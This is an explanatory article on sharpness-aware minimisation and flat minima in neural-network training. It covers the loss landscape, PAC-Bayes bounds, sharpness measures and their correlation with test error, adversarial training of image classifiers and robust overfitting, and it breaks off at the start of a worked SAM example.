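# Minimising loss sharpness to improve accuracy on clean and adversarial data

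## Training loss, test error and adversarial examples

Ordinary training looks for weights with which a neural network makes few errors on its training examples. Sharpness minimisation is a family of training methods that also try to keep the error low when those weights change slightly. Researchers use it to raise accuracy on ordinary test data, mainly through sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), and on inputs that an attacker has altered, mainly through adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). A rival approach averages the weights that a network passes through late in training, and often arrives at similar weights.

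### Training loss and test error

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values and gives out one score per class. Write $f_w$ for the network with weights $w$, and $(x_i, y_i)$ for a training image and its correct label. A loss function $\ell$, usually the cross-entropy, is large when the network assigns the correct class a low probability. The training loss is the average over all $n$ training examples:

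$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_w(x_i), y_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla_w L$ collects the derivatives of this loss with respect to every weight and points in the direction of steepest increase, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Computing the gradient over the whole training set for every step would cost too much. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore estimates it from a small random batch $B_k$ of examples:

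$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha_k \, \frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{i \in B_k} \nabla_w \ell(f_{w_k}(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the step size, or learning rate. A batch typically has between 32 and 512 examples, so each step is a noisy version of the step computed from the full training set. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

The goal of training a classifier is a low expected loss on new examples from the same source as the training data. The training loss is only an estimate of this expected loss, and a poor one for modern networks, which have enough weights to memorise their training sets. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* that the training loss of such a network has many minima with nearly the same value, and that these minima can differ considerably in their loss on new data. The difference between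 training and test performance is called the generalisation gap.

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with both batches of 256 examples and batches of a tenth of the training set, continuing each run until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy averaged above 98% in all cases, but test accuracy was lower with large batches on all six networks, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. The gap was widest for a convolutional network that sorted images into 100 classes. With large batches, its training accuracy was slightly higher (99.6%, compared with 99.1% for small batches), but its test accuracy was lower (57.8%, compared with 63.1%).

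### The loss landscape and the idea of flat minima

If a network had only two weights, one could draw its training loss as a surface, called the loss landscape, with the weights as map coordinates and the loss as height. Real networks have millions of weights, so nobody can draw the full surface, but researchers describe it in the same terms. Training moves the weights down into a valley, which may be narrow with steep sides (sharp) or broad (flat).

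The idea that flat valleys generalise better goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994). Their longer treatment, *Flat Minima* (1997), defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant, and argues that such minima generalise better because they have a shorter description length. Weights in a sharp valley must be specified to many digits, since a small rounding error would ruin the network, but a few digits are enough in a flat one. A network that takes fewer bits to describe is simpler, and simpler models are less prone to fit chance patterns in their training data. Keskar and colleagues revived the idea for deep networks. They measured how far the loss could climb inside a small box around each trained solution, and the large-batch solutions scored one to two orders of magnitude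 higher than the small-batch ones. They argued that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow valleys, while large-batch gradients have too little noise to do so.

*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) challenged that explanation, attributing the worse generalisation of large-batch training to fewer weight updates, since larger batches mean fewer steps over a fixed number of epochs. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adjusting the number of updates can close the gap completely. Large batches therefore do not necessarily make a network generalise badly. The experiments of Keskar and colleagues show that sharpness and test error were correlated, but not that one caused the other, so the case for minimising sharpness directly needs separate evidence.

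### The usual datasets and networks

Most of that evidence comes from image classification. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has the same format with 100 classes. The usual version of ImageNet has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcut connections that carry a signal past groups of layers. The number in its name is the number of layers, so ResNet-18 has 18. A WideResNet has more channels in each layer. WideResNet-28-10, for example, has 28 layers and ten times the basic width. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another using attention, the mechanism that language models use.

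### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly, yet receives the wrong class. "Slightly" needs a definition. On CIFAR-10 the usual rule lets the attacker change every pixel value, in each colour channel, by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. With pixels rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the rule reads

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = 8/255,$$

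where the norm picks out the largest change to any single value. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly when an attack works within this limit. Accuracy on unmodified images is natural, or clean, accuracy.

An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs with the same tool that trains the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes several smaller steps instead:

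$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_w(x^{t}), y)\right)$$

After each step, the projection $\Pi$ moves any value beyond the limit back to it. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit. The number in a name such as PGD-10 is the number of steps.

The main defence is to train on such inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form of a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. For a finite training set it reads:

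$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_w(x_i'), y_i)$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the permitted version of each image with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, each update runs PGD on the current batch and then takes an SGD step on the altered images. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for networks whose activation functions have kinks, or for an attack that finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

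"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a wide ResNet was less accurate on unmodified CIFAR-10 images after adversarial training with a seven-step attack (87.3%) than after ordinary training (95.2%). The adversarially trained network reached 45.8% against 20-step PGD. Adversarial training also required about eight gradient computations per weight update instead of one, because the attack needed seven.

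Testing with a weak attack overestimates robust accuracy, because the attack misses adversarial examples that exist. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, found that the final losses were tightly clustered, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This conjecture was too optimistic for testing other defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network's scores are very large, its probability for the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust even though its predictions are as easy to change as before.

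Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy and the other a loss that stays the same when all scores are multiplied by a common factor. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted class, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 published networks without random components, and by more than ten points for 13 of them. One network had 89.5% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under all four. For networks with sound adversarial training the difference was smaller, typically three to five points, but many claimed improvements are no larger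 than that, so a gain of two points under PGD alone is weak evidence of better robustness. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test, and a network that passes it may still fail against an attack designed for that network.

### Two landscapes, one loss

The formulas above contain two different gradients, which are often confused. The loss $\ell(f_w(x), y)$ depends on both the input $x$ and the weights $w$. The input loss landscape is the loss as a function of one image, with the weights fixed, and an attacker changes the image to increase this loss. The weight loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights, with the data fixed, and training changes the weights to reduce it. For CIFAR-10, the input landscape has 3,072 dimensions, and each image has its own landscape. The weight landscape can have tens of millions of dimensions, and changing any one weight can change the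 loss on all images at once.

"Flat" has two meanings here. Adversarial training flattens the input landscape around the training images by penalising any rise in loss within $\epsilon$ of them, while SAM flattens the weight landscape. Neither kind of flatness follows from the other by definition. A network's loss might barely respond to small changes in its weights and still rise sharply when an image is altered by 8/255.

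In adversarial training, the height of the weight loss landscape at $w$ is the worst-case loss found by the inner maximisation. Mapping this landscape therefore requires rerunning the attack at every new setting of the weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which introduced AWP, criticises earlier studies for reusing adversarial examples made for the original weights, because this severely underestimates the loss at other weights.

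### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks have a far larger generalisation gap than ordinarily trained ones. In the AWP paper, a ResNet-18 reached 84% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set after 200 epochs and 43% on the test set. According to the paper, the gap for ordinary training is below ten points.

Part of this gap opens late. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate to a tenth at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8%. From there it declined to 48.6%, while the robust loss on the training set went on falling. Clean test accuracy rose by half a point over the same stretch, so someone who watched only that figure would have noticed nothing wrong. This late decline is robust overfitting,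 and it also appeared on other datasets (the figures below convert error rates to accuracies; SVHN is a set of house-number photographs):

| Dataset | Limit per pixel value | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

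The ImageNet runs continued training a released network, and their final accuracy varied by several points from epoch to epoch, so the size of that last drop is less certain than the others.

Stopping training early is the remedy for overfitting that takes the least compute. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the weights that did best on them. Their ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust test accuracy, within 0.2 percentage points of the highest accuracy during the run. Other standard remedies did worse when training ran to the end: 44.8% with a tuned penalty on large weights, 51.2% with cutout (which masks a patch of each image) and 50.9% with mixup (which blends pairs of images). Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images clearly improved accuracy, to 59.8%.

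Early stopping also made other results less impressive. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean against robust accuracy, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% with the same type of network and the same 20-step attack. Both figures are slightly inflated because the stopping point was chosen by test performance, and Croce and Hein measured 53.4% under AutoAttack for a network from the study by Rice and colleagues. Even so, any method proposed to reduce robust overfitting has to beat the best checkpoint of plain adversarial training, since beating the last checkpoint may achieve no more than stopping early would.

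Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from robust overfitting. It occurs in networks trained with single-step FGSM, which people use because it takes much less compute than PGD. *Fast is better than free* (2020), which coined the term, describes robust accuracy against PGD suddenly falling to 0% on the training data. The network has adapted to the one-step attack and fails against a stronger one. Running PGD on a few training images reveals the collapse, whereas robust overfitting appears only on held-out data, under the same attack used in training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports one comparison in which FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00% robust accuracy and ten-step PGD training at 50.48%.

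FGSM treats the loss as linear up to the perturbation limit $\epsilon$, an approximation that worsens with distance. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* argues that a random first step helps because it shortens the average perturbation, keeping it where the loss is still nearly linear. The random step stops helping at larger $\epsilon$. Other fixes followed, but *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) argues that existing methods still did not adequately explain the mechanism.

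## Measuring sharpness and what it predicts

Testing whether flat minima generalise better requires a measure of flatness. Keskar and colleagues used the highest loss inside a small box around the trained weights. Later studies use many other measures, and two of these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same set of networks.

### Four measures of sharpness

Let $\delta$ be a small change to the trained weights $w$. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a ball whose size is the perturbation radius $\rho$:

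$$S_{\max}(w) = \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+\delta) - L(w)$$

Average-case sharpness is the mean rise when every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\rho$:

$$S_{\mathrm{avg}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\rho^2 I)}\big[L(w+\delta)\big] - L(w)$$

The same $\rho$ means a much longer step in the second formula, because noise on $k$ weights has a total length of about $\rho\sqrt{k}$.

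Two other measures come from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}(H)$, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most, and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Near a minimum, all four measures reduce to two. For a small step, a Taylor expansion gives

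$$L(w+\delta) \approx L(w) + \nabla L(w)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

and at a minimum the gradient term is zero. A step of length $\rho$ raises the remaining term most when it points along the steepest direction, where $\delta^\top H\delta = \rho^2\lambda_{\max}(H)$. With random noise, the products of different components average to zero and each squared component averages to $\rho^2$, which leaves only the diagonal of $H$. Hence

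$$S_{\max}(w) \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}(H), \qquad S_{\mathrm{avg}}(w) \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of both formulas, with an error of order $\rho^3$. It also shows that the two measures differ away from a minimum, where the gradient term still averages out under random noise but dominates the worst case, which becomes roughly $\rho\,\|\nabla L(w)\|$. For a network whose training stopped early, worst-case sharpness at a small radius therefore measures the slope and hardly depends on the curvature.

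Both definitions can use the whole training set or small parts of it. To compute m-sharpness, one finds the worst perturbation separately for each group of $m$ examples and averages the results. This average is at least as high as the value from a single perturbation shared by all examples, since each group gets the perturbation that raises its loss most. Foret and colleagues found that m-sharpness predicted the generalisation gap better for smaller $m$.

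### The PAC-Bayes argument

The best-known theoretical link between flatness and test error is a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Such a bound limits the average test loss over a distribution of networks, and the proof in the SAM paper uses it to bound the test loss of a single network.

The argument begins before training, with a probability distribution $P$ over weights, called the prior, which must not depend on the training data. Foret and colleagues use a Gaussian centred on zero. After training, they replace the single network $w$ with a distribution $Q$, which consists of $w$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of its $k$ weights. A theorem that McAllester published in 1999 then holds with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the draw of the $n$ training examples:

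$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L_{\text{test}}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[L] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(n/\eta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

Here $L_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on new examples. The KL divergence measures how far $Q$ lies from the prior, and so how much the weights had to change to fit the data. For these two Gaussians, with the best width for the prior, it equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{k}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\|w\|_2^2}{k\sigma^2}\right).$$

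That best width depends on the trained weights, which the theorem does not allow. The proof therefore uses a list of widths fixed in advance and adds a small penalty for choosing among them.

The penalty grows with the size of the weights relative to the noise level $\sigma$. At a flat minimum, the training loss hardly rises under strong noise, so $\sigma$ can be large and the penalty small. At a sharp minimum, strong noise would raise the first term on the right, so $\sigma$ must be small to keep that term low, and the penalty is large. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber similarly argued that weights in a flat valley need fewer digits.

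Two steps remain. Gaussian noise in many dimensions has a nearly constant length, so $\sigma$ can be set such that the noise almost always stays within the radius $\rho$. The average training loss over the cloud is then at most the highest loss in the ball, plus a small correction. The other step is an assumption, namely that adding noise to $w$ does not lower its test loss on average. Foret and colleagues expect this to hold at the end of training, though not for arbitrary weights. The result is their informal theorem. With high probability over the training set,

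$$L_{\text{test}}(w) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho} L(w+\delta) + h\!\left(\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2\right),$$

where $h$ is a strictly increasing function. The maximum on the right is the training loss plus the worst-case sharpness, and SAM minimises this sum. In place of $h$, whose exact form depends on details of the proof, Foret and colleagues use an ordinary penalty on large weights.

The bound is too loose to guarantee anything for networks of realistic size. It concerns losses between 0 and 1, so it is trivially true once the right-hand side exceeds 1. By the calculation in the proof, this happens whenever $\|w\|_2^2 > \rho^2(e^{4n/k}-1)$. For a network with ten million weights, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.05, which is typical for SAM, the bound is trivial for any weight vector longer than about 0.007. That is an average of about two millionths per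 weight, and trained networks have far larger weights.

Even a tight bound would not show that flatness causes good generalisation, because a sharp network's test loss may lie far below the upper limit. The proof gives no reason to prefer the worst case to the average over random noise. Its PAC-Bayes step bounds the average, and the maximum enters only because it is at least as large, apart from a small correction. The theorem also concerns sharpness over the whole training set, whereas m-sharpness, measured on small groups of examples, predicted generalisation better. Andriushchenko and colleagues caution that the VC dimension, a classical measure of how many patterns a class of models can fit, also appears in generalisation bounds, yet in practice it typically correlates with generalisation in the opposite direction from the one the bounds suggest.

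### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), showed that one can make a minimum as sharp as one likes without changing any of the network's predictions. Their argument uses the ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Dividing a ReLU's input by ten also divides its output by ten. One can therefore divide the weights of one layer by ten and multiply those of the next layer by ten without changing the function.

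A model with two weights is enough to see the effect. Let $f(x) = a\cdot\mathrm{relu}(bx)$, with one training example $x = 1$ whose target is 1, and a squared loss. For positive $b$,

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2.$$

Every pair with $ab = 1$ fits the example perfectly. At these points the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $a^2+b^2$ and 0. At $a = b = 1$ the largest eigenvalue is 2. At $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ it is 100.01, about fifty times as large, although the model gives the same output for every possible $x$. A single step confirms the difference. Adding 0.1 to $b$ raises the loss from zero to 0.005 at the first point and to 0.5 at the other.

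The trace has the same weakness, because it equals the largest eigenvalue here. The SAM bound does too, since the squared length of the weight vector also rises from 2 to 100.01 and $h$ grows with it, while the test error stays the same.

So low test error does not require low sharpness in any of the four senses above. Sharpness could still predict test error among the networks that people actually train, because the objection does not show that ordinary training ever ends at such lopsided weights. But training recipes produce weights of different sizes, for instance because they penalise large weights differently, so comparing raw sharpness across recipes mixes up curvature and scale.

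### Measures that allow for the scale of the weights

Adaptive sharpness removes this dependence by measuring each change relative to the weight it applies to. Kwon, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *ASAM* (2021), together with a training method based on it. In its worst-case form,

$$S^{\mathrm{adapt}}_{\max}(w) = \max_{\|\delta / |w|\,\|_p \le \rho} L(w+\delta) - L(w),$$

where the division is element by element. With $p = \infty$, each weight may change by at most a fraction $\rho$ of its own size. Near a minimum, with $p = 2$, the approximation from before still applies, except that every entry $H_{ij}$ of the Hessian is multiplied by $|w_i||w_j|$. In the two-weight model this turns all four entries into 1 wherever $ab = 1$, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both points.

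Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling of individual weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. They check that this covers the usual rescalings in ResNets and, to a good approximation, in vision transformers. Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the classifier's scores. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up all its scores changes no predicted class but pushes the cross-entropy towards zero, and the sharpness falls with it. A common fix, logit normalisation, divides each example's scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

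Relative flatness, which Petzka, Kamp and colleagues proposed in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2021), looks at a single layer, usually the last. Write $w_s$ for the row of weights that leads to output $s$ of that layer, and $H_{s,s'}$ for the block of second derivatives with respect to $w_s$ and $w_{s'}$. The measure is

$$\kappa = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{s,s'}).$$

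Despite the name, a high value means a sharp minimum. Multiplying the layer by ten makes the inner products a hundred times larger and the second derivatives a hundred times smaller, so they cancel. In the two-weight model, with $a$ as the last layer, $\kappa = a^2b^2 = 1$ at both points. The same cancellation occurs in the Fisher–Rao norm, which multiplies the gradient by the weights.

### How well the measures predict test error

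*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, did the most to promote sharpness as a predictor of generalisation. They trained many convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with varied settings and compared 40 candidate measures. According to Foret and colleagues, who used this result to motivate SAM, a sharpness-based measure had the highest correlation with generalisation. The result did not extend to every kind of sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite the study both for a strong correlation and as evidence that standard definitions of sharpness correlate poorly with generalisation. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), objected that the study's protocol could hide the settings in which a measure fails.

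Small convolutional networks without shortcut connections also differ greatly from the networks used later. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test on transformers and larger datasets, using measures to which the rescaling objection does not apply. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training examples, so that all networks in a group shared one loss landscape. To estimate the worst case, they applied AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD to the weights instead of the pixels.

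They report Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$. Across all pairs of networks in a group, $\tau$ is the share in which the sharper network has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower one. If flatter networks always had lower test error, $\tau$ would be 1, and if sharpness were irrelevant it would be near 0. The table gives the range of $\tau$ over the radii they tried, with and without logit normalisation. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions, BERT is an early language model, and MNLI is a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

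| Networks | Worst-case adaptive sharpness | Average-case adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | −0.42 to 0.09 | −0.55 to 0.46 |
| 54 vision transformers pre-trained on a larger ImageNet, then fine-tuned | −0.49 to −0.10 | −0.25 to −0.02 |
| 72 CLIP models, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.08 to 0.20 | −0.21 to 0.19 |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI | −0.11 to 0.05 | −0.37 to 0.04 |
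| ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.52 to 0.30 | −0.53 to 0.18 |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.68 to −0.07 | −0.46 to −0.10 |

Most of these values are near zero or negative, and a negative value means that flatter networks tended to have higher test error. The main exception is average-case sharpness with logit normalisation for the transformers trained on ImageNet, where $\tau$ was between 0.42 and 0.46. At 0.46, the sharper network had the higher test error in about 73% of pairs. Without normalisation, $\tau$ for the same networks was −0.55 at the smallest radius. With normalisation, $\tau$ was still negative (−0.11 to −0.25) for the networks pre-trained on the larger dataset. The measure is of little use as a predictor because it works for one group of networks but fails for the most closely related group.

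The transformer architecture, the size of the datasets, or the ImageNet networks' failure to reach a minimum might have hidden a real relationship in the large experiments. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed the CIFAR-10 experiments to rule these out. They trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers, varying the learning rate and the use of SAM, mixup and data augmentation (random changes to the training images), and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. They tried twelve definitions of sharpness at several radii. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharper networks clearly had higher test error, but this pattern did not hold when networks with different settings were pooled. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even among networks with the same settings, and many had the same test error although their sharpness differed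 tenfold.

The learning rate partly explains this. Higher learning rates led to flatter networks in these experiments. When ResNets are trained from scratch, a high learning rate can also improve generalisation, so flatter networks tend to be more accurate. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate can harm generalisation by erasing useful features the model learned from a much larger dataset. The CLIP results on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the usual classes, fit this explanation. The models with low learning rates were both sharper and more accurate, and $\tau$ was as low as −0.51 for worst-case sharpness.

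A simple model shows why no single sharpness measure could predict test loss well on every task. Suppose a linear predictor has coefficients $\beta_i = u_i v_i$, each the product of two weights, as in the model $a\cdot b$ above. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average-case sharpness at a minimum is proportional to the sum of the $|\beta_i|$, and worst-case sharpness to the largest $|\beta_i|$. A small sum suggests low test loss if the true relationship involves only a few of the inputs, but a small maximum is the better sign if it involves all of them about equally. In 200 such models trained on a task where only a few inputs mattered, average-case sharpness reached a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, and the two measures sometimes ranked the models in opposite orders.

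These correlations are across networks that differ in their whole training recipe, and a change such as stronger augmentation can lower test error for reasons that have little to do with curvature. SAM changes only one part of the recipe. It could therefore improve accuracy despite the weak correlation across groups of networks, and the close correlation within groups of ResNets is consistent with such a benefit.

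### Sharp minima with low test error

Two papers from 2025 look for sharp minima that generalise well and examine how they arise. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measure flatness by the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum. They move from the trained weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights in each part of the network, and record the distance $r$ at which the training loss passes a threshold. The volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$, where $n$ is the number of weights. With thousands of weights or more, the longest distance determines almost all of this average, so the estimate is crude. On image data, however, ranking the minima by the mean or shortest distance instead gave mostly the same order.

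Fan and colleagues vary the amount of training data. They train one network on 60 handwritten digits from MNIST and another on all 60,000, then measure both in the loss landscape of the 60 digits. Both networks fit these digits, but the one trained on more data sits in a much smaller, sharper region. It is also far more accurate on new digits (97.7%, compared with 67.5%). Results on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. They conclude that the small-data landscape contains sharp minima that generalise very well, but training misses them because flat minima take up so much more space. Adding data shrinks the regions around nearly all minima, but those around minima that generalise poorly shrink faster, so a minimum that generalises well eventually has the largest region.

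This is a counterexample to the claim that the flattest minimum is the best, but it offers little help to anyone with only 60 digits, because finding the sharp minimum required the information in the other 59,940. Fan and colleagues also trained networks on extra images with wrong labels. These networks also ended in small regions but had poor test accuracy, which suggests that most sharp minima are bad. With the amount of data held fixed, SAM found larger regions than AdamW, a standard optimiser, and its test accuracy was modestly higher.

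In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In one experiment, a small network separates two classes of points, one on an inner circle and one on an outer circle. Bringing the circles closer together forces the network to draw a tighter boundary. Over 100 random starts at each distance, every network classified all training and test points correctly, yet two measures of sharpness, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, rose as the gap narrowed. Training on random labels also raised both measures, and relative flatness went up by orders of magnitude more. A sharp minimum can therefore come from memorising noise or from learning a fine but real distinction.

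Their experiments on photographs are harder to interpret. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ten runs per setting, the averages were as follows (training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the reported gap):

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100.0% | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| SAM | 100.0% | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
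| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The flattest networks were the least accurate. However, sharpness shrinks towards zero as the training loss does, and neither measure corrects for this, as logit normalisation would. The networks with augmentation fitted the training images less closely, which probably explains much of the hundredfold differences in sharpness. The comparison between the baseline and SAM is more informative because both fitted the training set almost perfectly, although their training losses may still have differed.

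SAM is meant to reduce sharpness, but it can raise some measures of sharpness while lowering others. Foret and colleagues found that it lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 from about 24 to 1. Mason-Williams and colleagues instead measured the Fisher–Rao norm, relative flatness and "SAM-sharpness", which is the average change in loss over 100 perturbations, whereas SAM itself minimises the loss under the worst perturbation. Their other results do not consistently favour sharp minima. On CIFAR-100, a penalty on large weights raised relative flatness from 32 to 137 while test accuracy fell from 53.0% to 52.1%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, SAM on its own lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43 and raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%.

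## How sharpness-aware minimisation works

At each training step, SAM first moves the weights a short distance to a point where the loss is higher and computes the gradient there. It then uses this gradient to update the original weights, without computing curvature.

### The objective

From their PAC-Bayes bound, Foret and colleagues arrive at the problem

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+\delta) + \nu\|w\|_2^2.$$

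Here $\nu$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights.

Suppose a network has two minima with the same training loss, and the steepest curvature is 100 at one and 1 at the other. The highest loss within radius $\rho$ of a minimum exceeds the loss at the minimum by about half the curvature times $\rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.05$, the rise is 0.125 at the sharp minimum and 0.00125 at the flat one, so the SAM objective is lower at the flat minimum. It would still be lower there if the flat minimum's training loss were 0.1 higher, so minimising it can lead to a flatter minimum with a slightly worse fit.

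### From the objective to an update

Finding the exact maximum over millions of weights at every training step would take far too long. Foret and colleagues therefore treat the loss as linear within the ball. With $g = \nabla L(w)$,

$$L(w+\delta) \approx L(w) + \delta^\top g.$$

Among all changes of length at most $\rho$, the product $\delta^\top g$ is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient and uses the whole radius:

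$$\hat\delta(w) = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

A limit on the largest change to any single weight would instead give $\rho\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, the FGSM step applied to weights. In a test with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues got higher accuracy with the limit on the total length of the weight change.

The outer minimisation needs the gradient of $L(w+\hat\delta(w))$ with respect to $w$. Because $\hat\delta$ itself depends on $w$, the chain rule produces two terms:

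$$\nabla_w L(w+\hat\delta(w)) = \nabla L(w+\hat\delta) + \left(\frac{\partial\hat\delta}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla L(w+\hat\delta).$$

The second term contains the Hessian, since $\hat\delta$ is built from a gradient. Software can compute it without storing the whole matrix, but this takes extra time, so Foret and colleagues drop it. What remains is an ordinary gradient evaluated at the perturbed weights. In pseudocode, with learning rate $\alpha$:

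```
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch B of training examples
    g      ← gradient of the loss on B at w          (first backpropagation)
    δ      ← ρ · g / ‖g‖
    g_pert ← gradient of the loss on B at w + δ      (second backpropagation)
    w      ← w − α · g_pert                          (starts from w, not w + δ)
```

Backpropagation, which computes the gradient, accounts for most of the computation in training. SAM needs two backpropagations per step, one after the other, so a step takes about twice as long as a step of SGD. To keep their comparisons fair, Foret and colleagues trained the networks without SAM both for the same number of epochs and for twice as many, and reported the better result. SAM adds only one setting, $\rho$. They tried six values from 0.01 to 0.5 and found 0.05 a solid default.

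### One step by hand

Take a loss with two weights, steep in the first and shallow in the second:

$$L(w_1,w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(10w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

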